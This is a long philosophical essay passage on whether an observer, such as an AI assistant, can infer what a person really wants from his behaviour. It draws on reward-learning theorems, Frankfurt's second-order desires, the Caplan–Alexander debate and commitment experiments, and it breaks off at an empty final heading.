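A mixed record also doesn't have to mean that someone is unreliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who judge their options by several standards and have no way to trade one off against another. An evening with Ted may be better for Larry as company but worse for his standing in the family, and neither consideration outweighs the other. Larry still has to give Ted an answer, and if he says yes one week and no the next, he will look unreliable even though he is perfectly rational.

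### Unlimited data about behaviour

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems, by considering what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls the problem easy because a real observer would have far less data and computing power, but he thinks it remains wide open.

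The table already predicts Larry perfectly, so better predictions wouldn't help. An assistant that used it to imitate Larry would refuse Ted as often as Larry does. To act for Larry better than he does himself, the assistant needs to know which of his actions are mistakes. Rewarding a model for accuracy, which is the usual way to improve it, doesn't teach it this, because an accurate model has to predict Larry's mistakes as well as his considered choices.

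We could instead ask what the human brain is good at achieving overall. Christiano's best guess is something like reproductive success, but that isn't what we want to learn about Larry.

He allows that the problem is manageable in narrow areas where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another, but not designing a city. He doesn't claim to have shown that the general problem is insoluble. Cognitive science might one day solve it, though he thinks we are much more likely to learn that the question was not well defined.

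### Which assumptions would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. But their term covers two different things. "Fear makes Larry refuse evenings he would enjoy" is a factual claim about how his mind works, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of fear. "Choices that Larry makes out of fear should not count" is a judgement about which of his choices to respect. Larry's behaviour alone cannot establish either one, and each needs a different kind of support.

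People work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that human observers must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. We assume that this person is probably angry and that this is not a good thing, and we hardly notice that we are making assumptions.

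For Larry, the obvious assumption is that people do what they want more often than they do the opposite. This is a factual claim, and it is nearly true by definition if a desire is just a tendency to act. It rules out a Larry who always does the opposite of what he wants, but not one who does so only around his family, because he may still do what he wants most of the time.

Gorman and Armstrong also mention normative assumptions about how to resolve conflicts within a person. One is that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste. Another is that a person's unconscious prejudices and fears should be removed. In Larry's case, the first seems to favour his wish to lose the attraction, and the second seems to favour the attraction. Two observers could agree on every fact about him and still disagree about which assumption to use.

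Agreement among observers is also limited evidence of what an agent wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict what they will do and attributing preferences to people to satisfy those preferences. Ted can test a prediction about Larry by watching what Larry does. To test whether he has satisfied the right preference, Ted needs a further assumption, such as that Larry's later contentment would show it.

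#### Looking inside the agent

Two agents who behave identically may work differently inside. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She loses only if Bob holds both remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds are in her favour. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of that in the first.

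An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell the two apart. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. (In practice, the observer might also learn a lot by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards.)

This only works if the observer knows which quantity inside Alice stands for her chance of winning. If Alice is a program, her programmer may have labelled that quantity, but a brain has no such labels. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would answer no, unless the observer also had a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in the model.

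Part of such a rule would be factual. A scan might show that one process in Larry's brain draws him towards Ted's door and another holds him back, which would be good evidence that he does not have a planner that simply reverses his wishes. But the scan would not show whether the second process is an obstacle to what he values or part of what he values. If the observer knew everything each process did, any remaining disagreement would be largely normative.

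#### Asking the agent

Asking Larry what he wants would not settle the question, because his answers are also behaviour. Christiano's table already includes his answers to every question anyone could ask him, and a reversed planner could make him say the opposite of what he believes.

To use Larry's words as evidence, the observer has to make the factual assumptions that he is sincere and that he knows his own mind. The observer can partly test his sincerity by asking about things other people can check, such as whether he took the train on Friday. It is harder to test whether he knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

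If Larry's words and actions conflict, the observer must also decide which to trust. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix started with users' DVD ratings but found data on what they watched more useful for its business. That justified using the viewing data, but it didn't show that people valued the films they watched more than the films they praised. Deciding which to trust is partly a factual matter, since Larry may be lying or deceiving himself. If he is doing neither, and sincerely rejects something he keeps choosing, the decision is normative.

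#### Watching more, or intervening

An observer can also collect more varied evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something the other leaves open. They suggest watching people in several environments, as the city did for Larry.

An observer can learn more by experimenting. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) deals with hidden biases in users of AI systems, which an observer can only partly identify by watching. The paper adapts techniques for tampering with a learner's rewards so that the observer can diagnose these biases by deliberately changing something and seeing how the user responds. In Larry's case, Ted might invite him somewhere his parents could not possibly hear about.

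Suppose that Larry accepts. Concluding that fear of his parents had been holding him back requires assuming that he wanted the same thing all along and that only the risk changed. He may instead want different things when his parents are nearby. The assumption that his wants are stable is factual and often reasonable, but the experiment depends on it without testing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply after more experiments, because their observer already knows how Larry would respond to all of them.

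*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows how much an observer's conclusions can depend on what they assume about the agent. If the observer assumes only that the agent is learning, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible results shrinks to zero over time, they can find out which action it prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how it ranks the rest. If they instead assume noisy choice, they can estimate the whole reward function, with a limit on the error that depends on how often the agent visited each situation.

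### Choosing without knowing

An observer may have to act before settling these questions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all the reward functions that fit the evidence. They say most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss across all these reward functions is smallest. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the decision.

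We can apply this standard to the assistant who answers Ted's invitations at home. If D is either −1.39 or −2.77, declining is right in both cases, so the worst loss is 0 and the ambiguity is harmless. If D is either −1.39 or +1.39, declining and accepting could each lead to a loss of 1.39 for Larry. The assistant's best policy is then to toss a coin, for a worst expected loss of 0.69. Letting Larry decide is worse because he declines 80 per cent of the time, which gives an expected loss of 1.11 if he really wants to go.

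Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution. If the smallest worst-case loss is still too large, the observer has to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee. Their method also needs an assumption about the planner to determine which reward functions belong in the set. One option is to assume that a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed amount. The larger that amount, the more reward functions fit, and with no limit, the set contains all reward functions.

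A coin toss is a poor way to make Larry's social decisions. The method yields this answer because it is based only on the worst case, so the possibility that Larry acts against his own wishes counts as much as the possibility that he doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli choose this approach because they have no probabilities for the different reward functions. An assistant that put the chance of Larry acting against his wishes at 1 in 100 would decline, with an expected loss of about 0.01. But the assistant could not have got that probability from Larry's behaviour, which is equally likely whether he is acting on his wishes or against them.

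## What it is to want to want something

Larry can act against his own wishes by staying at home when he wants to see Ted, or by going to see Ted when he wishes he didn't want to. The usual terms for a wish about one's own desires come from Harry Frankfurt.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) tried to explain what makes someone a person. Many animals want things, and some even seem to deliberate. As far as he could tell, only humans also want to have, or not to have, particular desires.

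### Frankfurt's definitions

Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. In his sense, a man can want to do something even if he feels nothing at the thought of it, would much rather do something else, or sincerely believes that he doesn't want to do it. First-order desires like these often don't lead to action. A person's will, as Frankfurt uses the term, is a desire that moves them all the way to action. If Larry firmly intends to stay at home but a stronger desire to see Ted takes him to Ted's door, that desire was his will.

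A second-order volition is a second-order desire in which the person wants a particular desire to be his will. A celibate priest might not mind being attracted to people as long as he acts on his desire to keep his vow. He has a second-order volition but, unlike Larry, he doesn't want to lose his attraction altogether.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three addicts, who all have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it:

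| Addict | First-order desires | Second-order volition |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and to refrain | That the desire to refrain should win |
| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | None |
| Willing | To take the drug | That the desire to take it should win |

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He counts all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton addict may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks himself whether he wants the craving to move him to act.

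All three addicts take the drug whenever the craving comes, so a record of their drug use would not distinguish them. Frankfurt still thinks the willing addict takes it of his own free will, because he wants to act on the craving, even though he would have taken the drug anyway. He adds that the unwilling addict makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" by siding with it, though Knobe and others doubt that second-order desires can do this.

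Second-order volitions don't have to be moral or even well considered. Frankfurt allows that someone may form them capriciously, without thinking about what is at stake. If endorsing a desire means approving of it on reflection, a person can have a second-order volition in favour of a desire without endorsing it.

### Wanting a craving without wanting the drug

Frankfurt also describes a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He therefore wants to crave it. He wants a real desire, which would incline him to take the drug, and not merely the sensations that go with a craving. But he doesn't want to take it, and before the craving starts he might sensibly make sure that he can't get any.

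Someone can want to want a thing without wanting it, but Frankfurt thinks this is not true of second-order volitions. If a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him, he must already want to concentrate. Frankfurt admits in a footnote that there may be exceptions, such as a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is.

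A case in a university handout is harder to reconcile with the rule. *Second Order Desires (Frankfurt)* (Lee, 2004) describes a 19-year-old man who has no desire for sex with anyone, believes other men his age do, and wishes he did too. Suppose he also hopes the desire, once he has it, will lead him to find a partner. He then wants to act on a desire he doesn't have yet. Frankfurt could reply that the young man must already want sex in some weak sense, but it seems more natural to say he wants to want it later. The rule is most convincing when the volition is about what someone does now.

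Whether a second-order desire comes with a first-order one also depends on why the person has the second-order desire. The physician wants to crave the drug because the craving would be useful, and Alicorn's sleepy person wants to like Mountain Dew for the same reason. They need to want what the new desire would help them do, not the drug or the drink itself.

People can also want a desire for its own sake. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Economists usually treat this as a way of protecting his present preference from a later one. *Preferences among preferences*, an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, argues that he also wants to feel the longing itself. On this reading, he wants to want to yield but doesn't want to yield. On a simpler reading, he wants only to hear the song and puts up with the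 longing. But if he values the longing, he can value it before he has any desire to steer towards the Sirens.

Someone who wants to have a desire because he thinks its object is good probably has some of that desire already. A man who thinks he ought to visit his lonely aunt, and wishes he wanted to, probably feels some inclination to go. But a severely depressed person may think a visit would be good and feel no inclination to make it. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can sincerely judge something good and be wholly unmoved by it. If Larry wants to lose his attraction because he thinks sex with a man is wrong, he probably has a first-order desire not to have sex with a man. If he wants to lose it only to please his family, he may have no objection to the sex.

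### Preferences among preferences

A desire about a desire can look like a contradiction when we write it down. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *Preference among Preferences* (1974) by treating a preference as a relation between sentences. Take a smoker, and let S be "I smoke" and N be "I don't smoke". If he prefers smoking, we write S pref N. This is itself a sentence, so it can appear on either side of another "pref". If the smoker wishes that he preferred not to smoke, both of these are true of him:

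S pref N

(N pref S) pref (S pref N)

In words, he prefers smoking to not smoking, but he would prefer to have the opposite preference. These two preferences are consistent because the first is between two ways of acting and the second is between two ways of being inclined to act. He would contradict himself if he had both S pref N and N pref S.

In Jeffrey's wider theory, the value to someone of a sentence being true is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that craving the drug without taking it is worth 10 to the physician, not craving it is worth 6, and craving it and taking it is worth 0. If the chance that he gives in to the craving is q, the craving is worth 10(1 − q) to him. He therefore wants the craving only if q is below 0.4, so he has a good reason to lock the drug away first.

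One objection to Jeffrey's approach is that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences he already has. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to a smoker, not smoking is worth 3, and he will do whatever he prefers. If nothing else matters to him, preferring to smoke gets him 5 and preferring not to gets him 3, so he should prefer to prefer smoking.

A natural reply is that the unwilling smoker also cares about the craving itself. Suppose being free of it is worth a further 4 to him. While he has the craving, he gets 5 from smoking and 3 from abstaining, so he smokes. If he lost the craving and didn't smoke, he would get 7. He can coherently prefer smoking today and still wish he had no taste for it, but only because the craving matters to him apart from what it makes him do.

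The economist Amartya Sen wanted to compare whole preference rankings rather than single preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objected to economists giving each person one ranking and using it for everything. According to a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), they expect this one ranking to reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. Sen thought someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

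His alternative is a ranking of rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of a person who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more". Let V be the vegetarian dish and L the lamb. There are two possible rankings:

R1: V > L

R2: L > V

The diner's tastes follow R2, but he ranks R1 above R2. That is, he likes lamb better but would prefer to be someone who likes the vegetarian dish better. With a third dish there would be six possible rankings, two of which put lamb last. He might want to have one of those two and not care which.

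The same blog post points out that the higher ranking can affect what he does. He may order the vegetarian dish while still liking lamb better. An observer who infers his tastes from what he orders would then conclude that his ranking is R1, the one he wishes he had.

Jeffrey's notation lets a person compare having a desire with anything else that matters to him, so we could ask how many evenings of gossip Larry would put up with to be rid of his attraction. Sen's rankings can be compared only with one another, but they make it easy to write down, as three separate rankings, what Larry enjoys, what he thinks he should do and what he chooses.

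### Two senses of "want"

The gap between what someone chooses and what he likes also appears in everyday uses of "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man longs to go for a walk in the country, but a note arrives from an acquaintance who is badly depressed and relies on his company, so the man reluctantly visits him instead. He says afterwards that he didn't want to visit at all. But nobody forced him, so it also seems right to say that he wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

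Heathwood thinks both claims are true, because "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. In this sense, people want to do whatever they do voluntarily, and the choices they would make between things determine how much they want each one. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, to want something is to find it appealing and look forward to it with some enthusiasm. The man in the example was attracted to the walk but not to the visit.

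Heathwood uses the distinction to defend the view that people are better off when they get what they want. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but let your friend have it, and never regret it. You got the outcome you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but Heathwood thinks it would be odd to say that giving up the slice was best for you. He concludes that only desires involving genuine attraction count towards well-being.

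Larry can therefore want to see Ted in one sense and not in the other. On an evening when he freely declines, he most wants, in the behavioural sense, to stay at home. He may still find the thought of seeing Ted more appealing than anything else he could do. The D an observer estimates from his answers measures only behavioural wanting. Heathwood notes that economists like this kind partly because choices reveal it, and replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of well-being true.

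His distinction also applies to second-order desires, although he doesn't use it that way. By paying for the programme, Larry shows that he wants, in the behavioural sense, something he expects to result from paying. Even if that is the loss of his attraction, he may see losing it as a duty with no appeal, which is how the man in Gosling's example sees his visit. He might also long to be free of the attraction but never pay to get rid of it.

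The two senses also explain how someone can wish for a desire he already seems to have. Gosling's visitor might wish he wanted to see his friend. He does want to in the behavioural sense, since he goes, but he has no enthusiasm about going and wishes he did.

### Whether second-order desires are anything extra

Several readers who discussed Alicorn's essay online thought she had overcomplicated the subject. One suggested that a person who "wants to want" something has parts that want different things. In this account, one part narrates the person's actions and another controls them, so the narrating part usually doesn't get what it wants and complains. Another reader saw second-order desires as by-products of ordinary goals, such as staying alert or being a certain kind of person.

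A perfectly rational agent can have desires about its desires, though a third reader argued otherwise. The reader reasoned that if drinking the Mountain Dew lowers utility by 1 and being awake raises it by 2, the sleepy person should drink it and stop worrying. This is good advice about whether to drink it, but the person would gain more by coming to like the taste. If drinking it added 1 instead of subtracting 1, the total would rise from 1 to 3, and a perfectly rational agent would want that change if it had to give up nothing to get it.

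The wish to like Mountain Dew is a desire about a desire, even though it comes from the goal of staying awake. Similarly, Larry wants a train ticket only to get to the city, but he still wants the ticket.

#### Turning Larry's case around

Another reader pointed out that it isn't always obvious which desire is first-order. Suppose Larry's upbringing left him with real disgust at the thought of sex with a man. His desire to avoid it is then first-order. He also likes Ted a great deal, and sometimes wishes God were less hostile to homosexuality. The reader called this wish second-order, which reverses the roles of Larry's upbringing and his affection for Ted.

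By Frankfurt's definition, the wish about God is also first-order, because it is about God, not Larry's desires. But another commenter imagined Darryl, who is also gay and finds it repulsive, and who wants to stop feeling that way. If his disgust includes a desire to avoid sex with men, his wish to lose it is second-order.

Larry and Darryl may feel the same attraction and the same disgust but differ in which one they want to lose. A desire's level depends only on what the desire is about, not on whether it came from someone's upbringing or seems alien to him.

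One man could also have both wishes, wanting to lose the attraction when he is in church and the disgust when he is with Ted. Frankfurt thinks that someone who can't resolve such a conflict between his second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. He would then have no settled preference about which of his first-order desires to act on.

#### What competing first-order desires leave out

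A simpler description of Larry, with only his attraction to Ted and his disgust, would explain why he hesitates, why he sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, and why he feels bad either way. A wanton could have exactly this conflict. Frankfurt notes that the wanton addict is never wholly satisfied, because one of his desires always goes unmet, but he doesn't care which one.

The simpler description is worse at explaining what Larry tries to change. In the earlier example, his attraction adds 3 to the value of an evening with Ted and his aversion subtracts 2.15, so an evening in the city, where gossip doesn't matter, is worth 0.85 to him. Without the aversion, it would be worth 3. Without the attraction, he would stay at home and get 0, so even by his current desires he would lose evenings worth 0.85 each. On these numbers, a man who cared only about satisfying his first-order desires for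 such evenings would rather lose the aversion, as Darryl would, but Larry pays to lose the attraction.

A second-order desire to lose his attraction to Ted would explain why Larry pays for a programme that removes it rather than one that removes his disgust. It would also explain why he might hate the attraction on an evening when Ted is away and there is nothing to refuse. But he may be paying to please his parents or to stay out of trouble, or perhaps because nobody sells a programme that removes disgust.

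Someone who doubts that there are second-order desires could say that Larry is simply protecting his self-image. This explanation avoids second-order desires only if the image he wants is not about his desires. If he wants to be known as a man who married and had children, the simpler description is enough. But if he wants to be a man who feels no desire for other men, he has a second-order desire, even if we call it protecting his self-image.

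## Behavioural tests for a second-order desire

Paying for the programme is the only thing Larry does that looks like an attempt to change a desire rather than just how he spends an evening. But he might have paid for other reasons, and an observer would like a test that also works for other people. One possible test is how a person responds to threats and rewards. Another is whether the person prefers to have fewer options.

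### Changing behaviour with a threat

In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) starts with the distinction in consumer theory between constraints and preferences. Someone who doesn't buy a sports car may be unable to afford it (a constraint) or may want other things more (a preference). A paralysed man faces a constraint, because he can't walk however much he wants to. Caplan argues that most mental illness consists of unusual preferences rather than constraints. In his view, an alcoholic has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and people diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have a strong dislike of work and a strong taste for variety.

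For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the gun-to-the-head test. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic would make him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If even the gun would make no difference, he very probably can't stop. Much weaker incentives often work in practice. Caplan cites studies in which hard drug use fell when the price rose, and others in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs quit at once for a moderate payment.

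Many of these people say that they want to quit. In his 2006 article, Caplan is suspicious of such statements because expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame. In *The Depression Preference*, he takes them more seriously by separating preferences from meta-preferences. People with a gene that makes them dislike coriander didn't choose the dislike and are able to eat coriander, but they strongly prefer not to. Caplan bets that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving, even though they prefer to drink while they have it. He also bets that most gay people in the intolerant world of 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight, and he thinks many gay teenagers still would, "to fit in and avoid conflict".

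Caplan accepts that people have second-order desires, but his test can't detect them. Mimi would presumably put down the syringe at gunpoint whether she hated her craving, welcomed it or had no opinion about it. Larry would visit Ted or stay at home, whichever he was ordered to do at gunpoint, but this shows only that he can do either. No threat would stop him finding Ted attractive, and the attraction is what he wants to lose. If a preference is something that responds to incentives, then how Larry spends his evenings is a preference and his attraction to Ted is a constraint.

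### Goals and urges

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, objects that the test would also classify many physical illnesses as preferences. He once had a form of shingles that itches without a visible rash, and he scratched so much that it embarrassed him. He would have stopped at gunpoint, so on Caplan's account he had simply acquired a preference for scratching.

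Alexander thinks the word "preference" covers two things here. He calls a preference a goal if the person endorses it and wants to have it, and an urge if the person would rather not have it. (He treats endorsing a desire as the same thing as having a second-order desire for it, which Rachel's case gives some reason to doubt.) In his example, a machine beams rays into Caplan's head and gives him an almost irresistible urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan would lose his job and his friends, and he wouldn't enjoy the slapping or think it reasonable. Alexander hopes everyone would agree that Caplan should find and destroy the machine, even though he is, in a sense, doing what he prefers.

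In Alexander's model, the brain compares the strengths of a person's preferences and acts on the strongest. Alice has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, and her goal of attending has a strength of 100. Just before she leaves, she gets a terrible migraine, which gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room. She misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death would have added 9,999 to the strength of her reasons for going, and she would have gone and been miserable there.

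Ordinary incentives work the same way. In another of his examples, a man's goal of staying sober for his family starts at 100 and his urge to drink at 200. A drug takes 20 off the urge, and a new group of friends at Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) adds 20 to the goal. Therapy adds another 10, and his boss's threat to fire him, a book on self-control, and a $20,000 deposit that he will lose if he drinks add 20 each. The goal is now at 190 and the urge at 180, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies and he stops going to AA. The goal falls to 170, the urge rises to 200, and he starts drinking again.

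The numbers show how an addict can respond to incentives and still act against his goals most of the time. But an observer can't tell from them which preference is the goal. Any incentive worth more than 100 would get Alice to the chapel, so finding the smallest one that works would measure the gap between her two preferences. The gap would be the same if she endorsed the wish to stay in her room and saw the wedding as a temptation. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need other evidence, such as what she says, what she regrets or what she gives up to change.

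The distinction also fits Larry awkwardly. Alexander admits that gay people in a traditional religious community have strong urges towards relationships they don't endorse, and would probably rather be straight. If a disease is whatever produces strong urges that a person doesn't endorse, then their sexuality would be a disease, and so would the ordinary hunger of someone of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a supermodel. Alexander doubts that any definition of disease avoids all such problems. He would let people decide which preferences to change, and thinks a liberal society should support them. For Larry, that would mean supporting a wish that most readers suspect came from his upbringing.

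Caplan had already raised this problem in January 2020, in a reply to an older post of Alexander's. He bet that most gay teenagers would take a pill that permanently removed their same-sex attraction, and asked whether this shows that they are sick. He thinks it doesn't. Nearly everyone wishes they were less lazy or more patient, so wanting different preferences is a normal part of life and doesn't turn the existing ones into a disorder. This is a more comfortable account of gay teenagers than Alexander's, but it applies equally to the man who keeps slapping himself, and in his case it seems to miss what is wrong.

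The two still disagreed in 2023. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander complains that Caplan never answered his main arguments. One is that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. A man who normally tires after running 5 km might manage another 2 km if a demon threatened to kill him, and then another 100 metres to save his family, before collapsing. It seems arbitrary to call the last 100 metres he ran a matter of preference and the next 100 impossible. Another argument is that an itch involves both, because people can choose not to scratch but can't choose not to itch, even at gunpoint.

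Alexander sees no deep difference between a religious gay man in the 1950s who wants to be straight and a straight man who wishes he were gay because it would be easier to find partners. He says Caplan has pressed him to accept either that all mental illness is just preference or that homosexuality is an illness. Alexander rejects this choice because he thinks calling something an illness is partly a value judgement, and that this judgement doesn't depend on whether the thing is a preference or a constraint.

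### People who seek treatment

Going to a clinic seems to reveal more about second-order desires than giving in to a threat does. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the 2015 post that began the exchange, Alexander estimates that about 95 per cent of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital choose to go. He describes an alcoholic who gives up drinking and attends AA three times a week for three years, then gets drunk after one very bad day and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. The man would be unlikely to go to such lengths if he only wanted an excuse for drinking.

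Caplan replies that people often call something a disease because it is convenient, without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. People who don't want to go to a party likewise say they can't. He adds that remorse doesn't show that someone is ill, since Judas felt it too. These are fair points about illness, but a wish to be free of the craving better explains the three years of meetings.

The philosopher Chandra Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, argues against Caplan's view that people always do what they most want. Sripada thinks that people also regulate their impulses, and that this regulation has limits. In one standard laboratory task, people see the name of one colour printed in ink of another and have to name the ink colour, which requires holding back their habit of reading the word.

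Sripada objects that the gun-to-the-head test covers only a single moment. Someone with obsessive compulsive disorder may have hundreds of urges to wash in a day. Each is fairly easy to resist, but resisting all of them is unpleasant and leaves little capacity for planning or thinking about anything else. In ADHD, occasional failures are enough to cause trouble. To use invented numbers, someone who resists 99 per cent of 200 distractions a day still gives in about twice. Similarly, Larry might be able to refuse Ted on any given evening but not every evening for thirty years.

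Sripada also doubts that Caplan can explain why people seek treatment by appealing to meta-preferences. If a depressed person most prefers to lie in bed, it is puzzling that they go to a clinic week after week to get rid of that preference. If their wish to get rid of it is stronger, then lying in bed isn't what they most prefer, and some constraint must be stopping them from doing what they do most prefer.

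The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. The unwilling smoker, who would be better off without his craving, smokes every day and would still pay for a cure. These choices are consistent because at home he chooses between smoking and abstaining, and at the clinic between keeping the craving and losing it. Regular visits to a clinic are therefore good evidence of a second-order desire, but they don't show that the patient has lost control. Research on how people regulate their impulses is better evidence for loss of control.

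### Choosing to have fewer options

Treatment is meant to change the desire. People can also leave the desire as it is and remove the opportunity to act on it, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast and as some do by limiting their own screen time. In standard economic theory this makes no sense, because a person can ignore an option they don't want.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who first chooses a menu of options and later chooses one option from it. The person has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer a menu with some of the options removed. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the formula for the value of a menu:

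value = max(u + v) − max(v)

Here u is an option's commitment value, meaning how good it seems when the person chooses in advance and nothing else will be available, and v is how tempting the option is when the time comes. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. They then lose the v of the most tempting option on the menu minus the v of the option they picked, a loss called the cost of self-control. Someone who gives in to the strongest temptation has no such loss, but ends up with an option that has a lower u.

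Suppose that staying at home has u = 4 and v = 0 for Larry, and that visiting Ted has u = 1. The menus then have these values:

| Menu | If visiting has v = 5 | If visiting has v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home only | 4 | 4 |
| Home or Ted | max(4, 6) − 5 = 1, and he goes | max(4, 3) − 2 = 2, and he stays in |
| Ted only | 1 | 1 |

With v = 5, Larry goes to see Ted, and an observer who saw only his evenings would conclude that he prefers Ted's company to staying in. Yet he would give up 3 units of value to prevent the invitation. With v = 2, he always stays at home, so the observer would see no sign that Ted attracts him. But resisting leaves him 2 units worse off, and he would give up that much to avoid being asked.

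The observer could tell the two apart before Larry acts. Having the choice is worth more to Larry than having to go if he expects to resist, but not if he expects to give in. The observer learns less about the strength of a temptation that wins, because the choice would be worth 1 whether v were 5 or 50.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never produces one that is better than both or worse than both. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose Larry longs for Ted on half of his evenings and for a drink at a bar on the other half. Both options have u = 1, and each has v = 5 on the evenings he longs for it and v = 0 on the others. If he can only stay in or see Ted, he gives in on half of his evenings, and the menu is worth 2.5 on average. The same is true if he can only stay in or go to the bar. With all three options,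 he gives in every evening, and the menu is worth 1, less than either smaller menu.

This model, like the one of the walkers looking for lunch, treats what a person would choose in advance as what they value. If Larry looks forward to seeing Ted but loses his nerve at the door, the visit has the high u and staying at home has the high v. Larry might ask Ted to collect him by car so that he can't back out.

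### Experiments on commitment

Caplan thinks that people would buy many more commitments if they were often at odds with themselves. His example is stickK.com, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions. He argues that if models that divide a person into several selves mattered much in practice, the site would be a tech giant, but it is tiny. Since the 2000s, economists have tested the demand for commitment more directly.

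In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman report offering smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Account holders paid money in for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Of the smokers offered an account, 11 per cent opened one. Smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect was still there in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, about 3 in every 11 of them quit because of it.

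Smokers who opened an account evidently wanted to make smoking more expensive for themselves. Someone who hates the craving would do that, but so would someone who doesn't mind the craving and only wants to avoid lung cancer. The 89 per cent who declined are also hard to interpret. Some may have been happy to smoke, some may have been sure they could quit unaided, and some may have wanted desperately to stop but expected to fail, in which case the account would only have cost them money. The last group is also a problem for Caplan's argument about stickK.com, since people who usually fail to resist a desire have little reason to bet that they will succeed.

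In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018), Toussaert looked for people like the Larry who resists. Participants did a tedious task that required attention, and the temptation was to stop and read a story. They first ranked menus that did or did not give them access to the story. A random procedure then decided which menu they got, so some people who preferred not to have access to the story got it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer would expect of someone who resists with effort. When they had access to the story, nearly all of them resisted it. An observer who saw only their work on the task would have had no reason to think the story tempted them.

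The results in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera et al., 2022) are more troubling for the method. The researchers offered contracts to 1,248 members of a gym. A contract to go more penalised members who came too rarely and offered them no financial gain, so on the usual view only someone who expected a problem with self-control would want it. Many members accepted, and they did exercise more. But about half of the people who accepted this contract also accepted one that penalised them for coming too often.

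It is hard to think of a conflict between someone's desires that would explain wanting both contracts. Carrera and colleagues think much of the take-up reflects noise in how people value an unfamiliar contract. People may also feel some social pressure to accept what a researcher offers. Accepting a contract was only weakly related to separate measures of self-control problems. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of such problems, demand for the contracts fell, although under the usual theory it should have risen.

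The three experiments are reasonably consistent with each other. Some people want to restrict their own choices, and in Toussaert's study their later behaviour matched what they had asked for. But accepting a single commitment is weak evidence about any one person unless the observer also knows whether that person would have accepted the opposite one.

### Larry's payment

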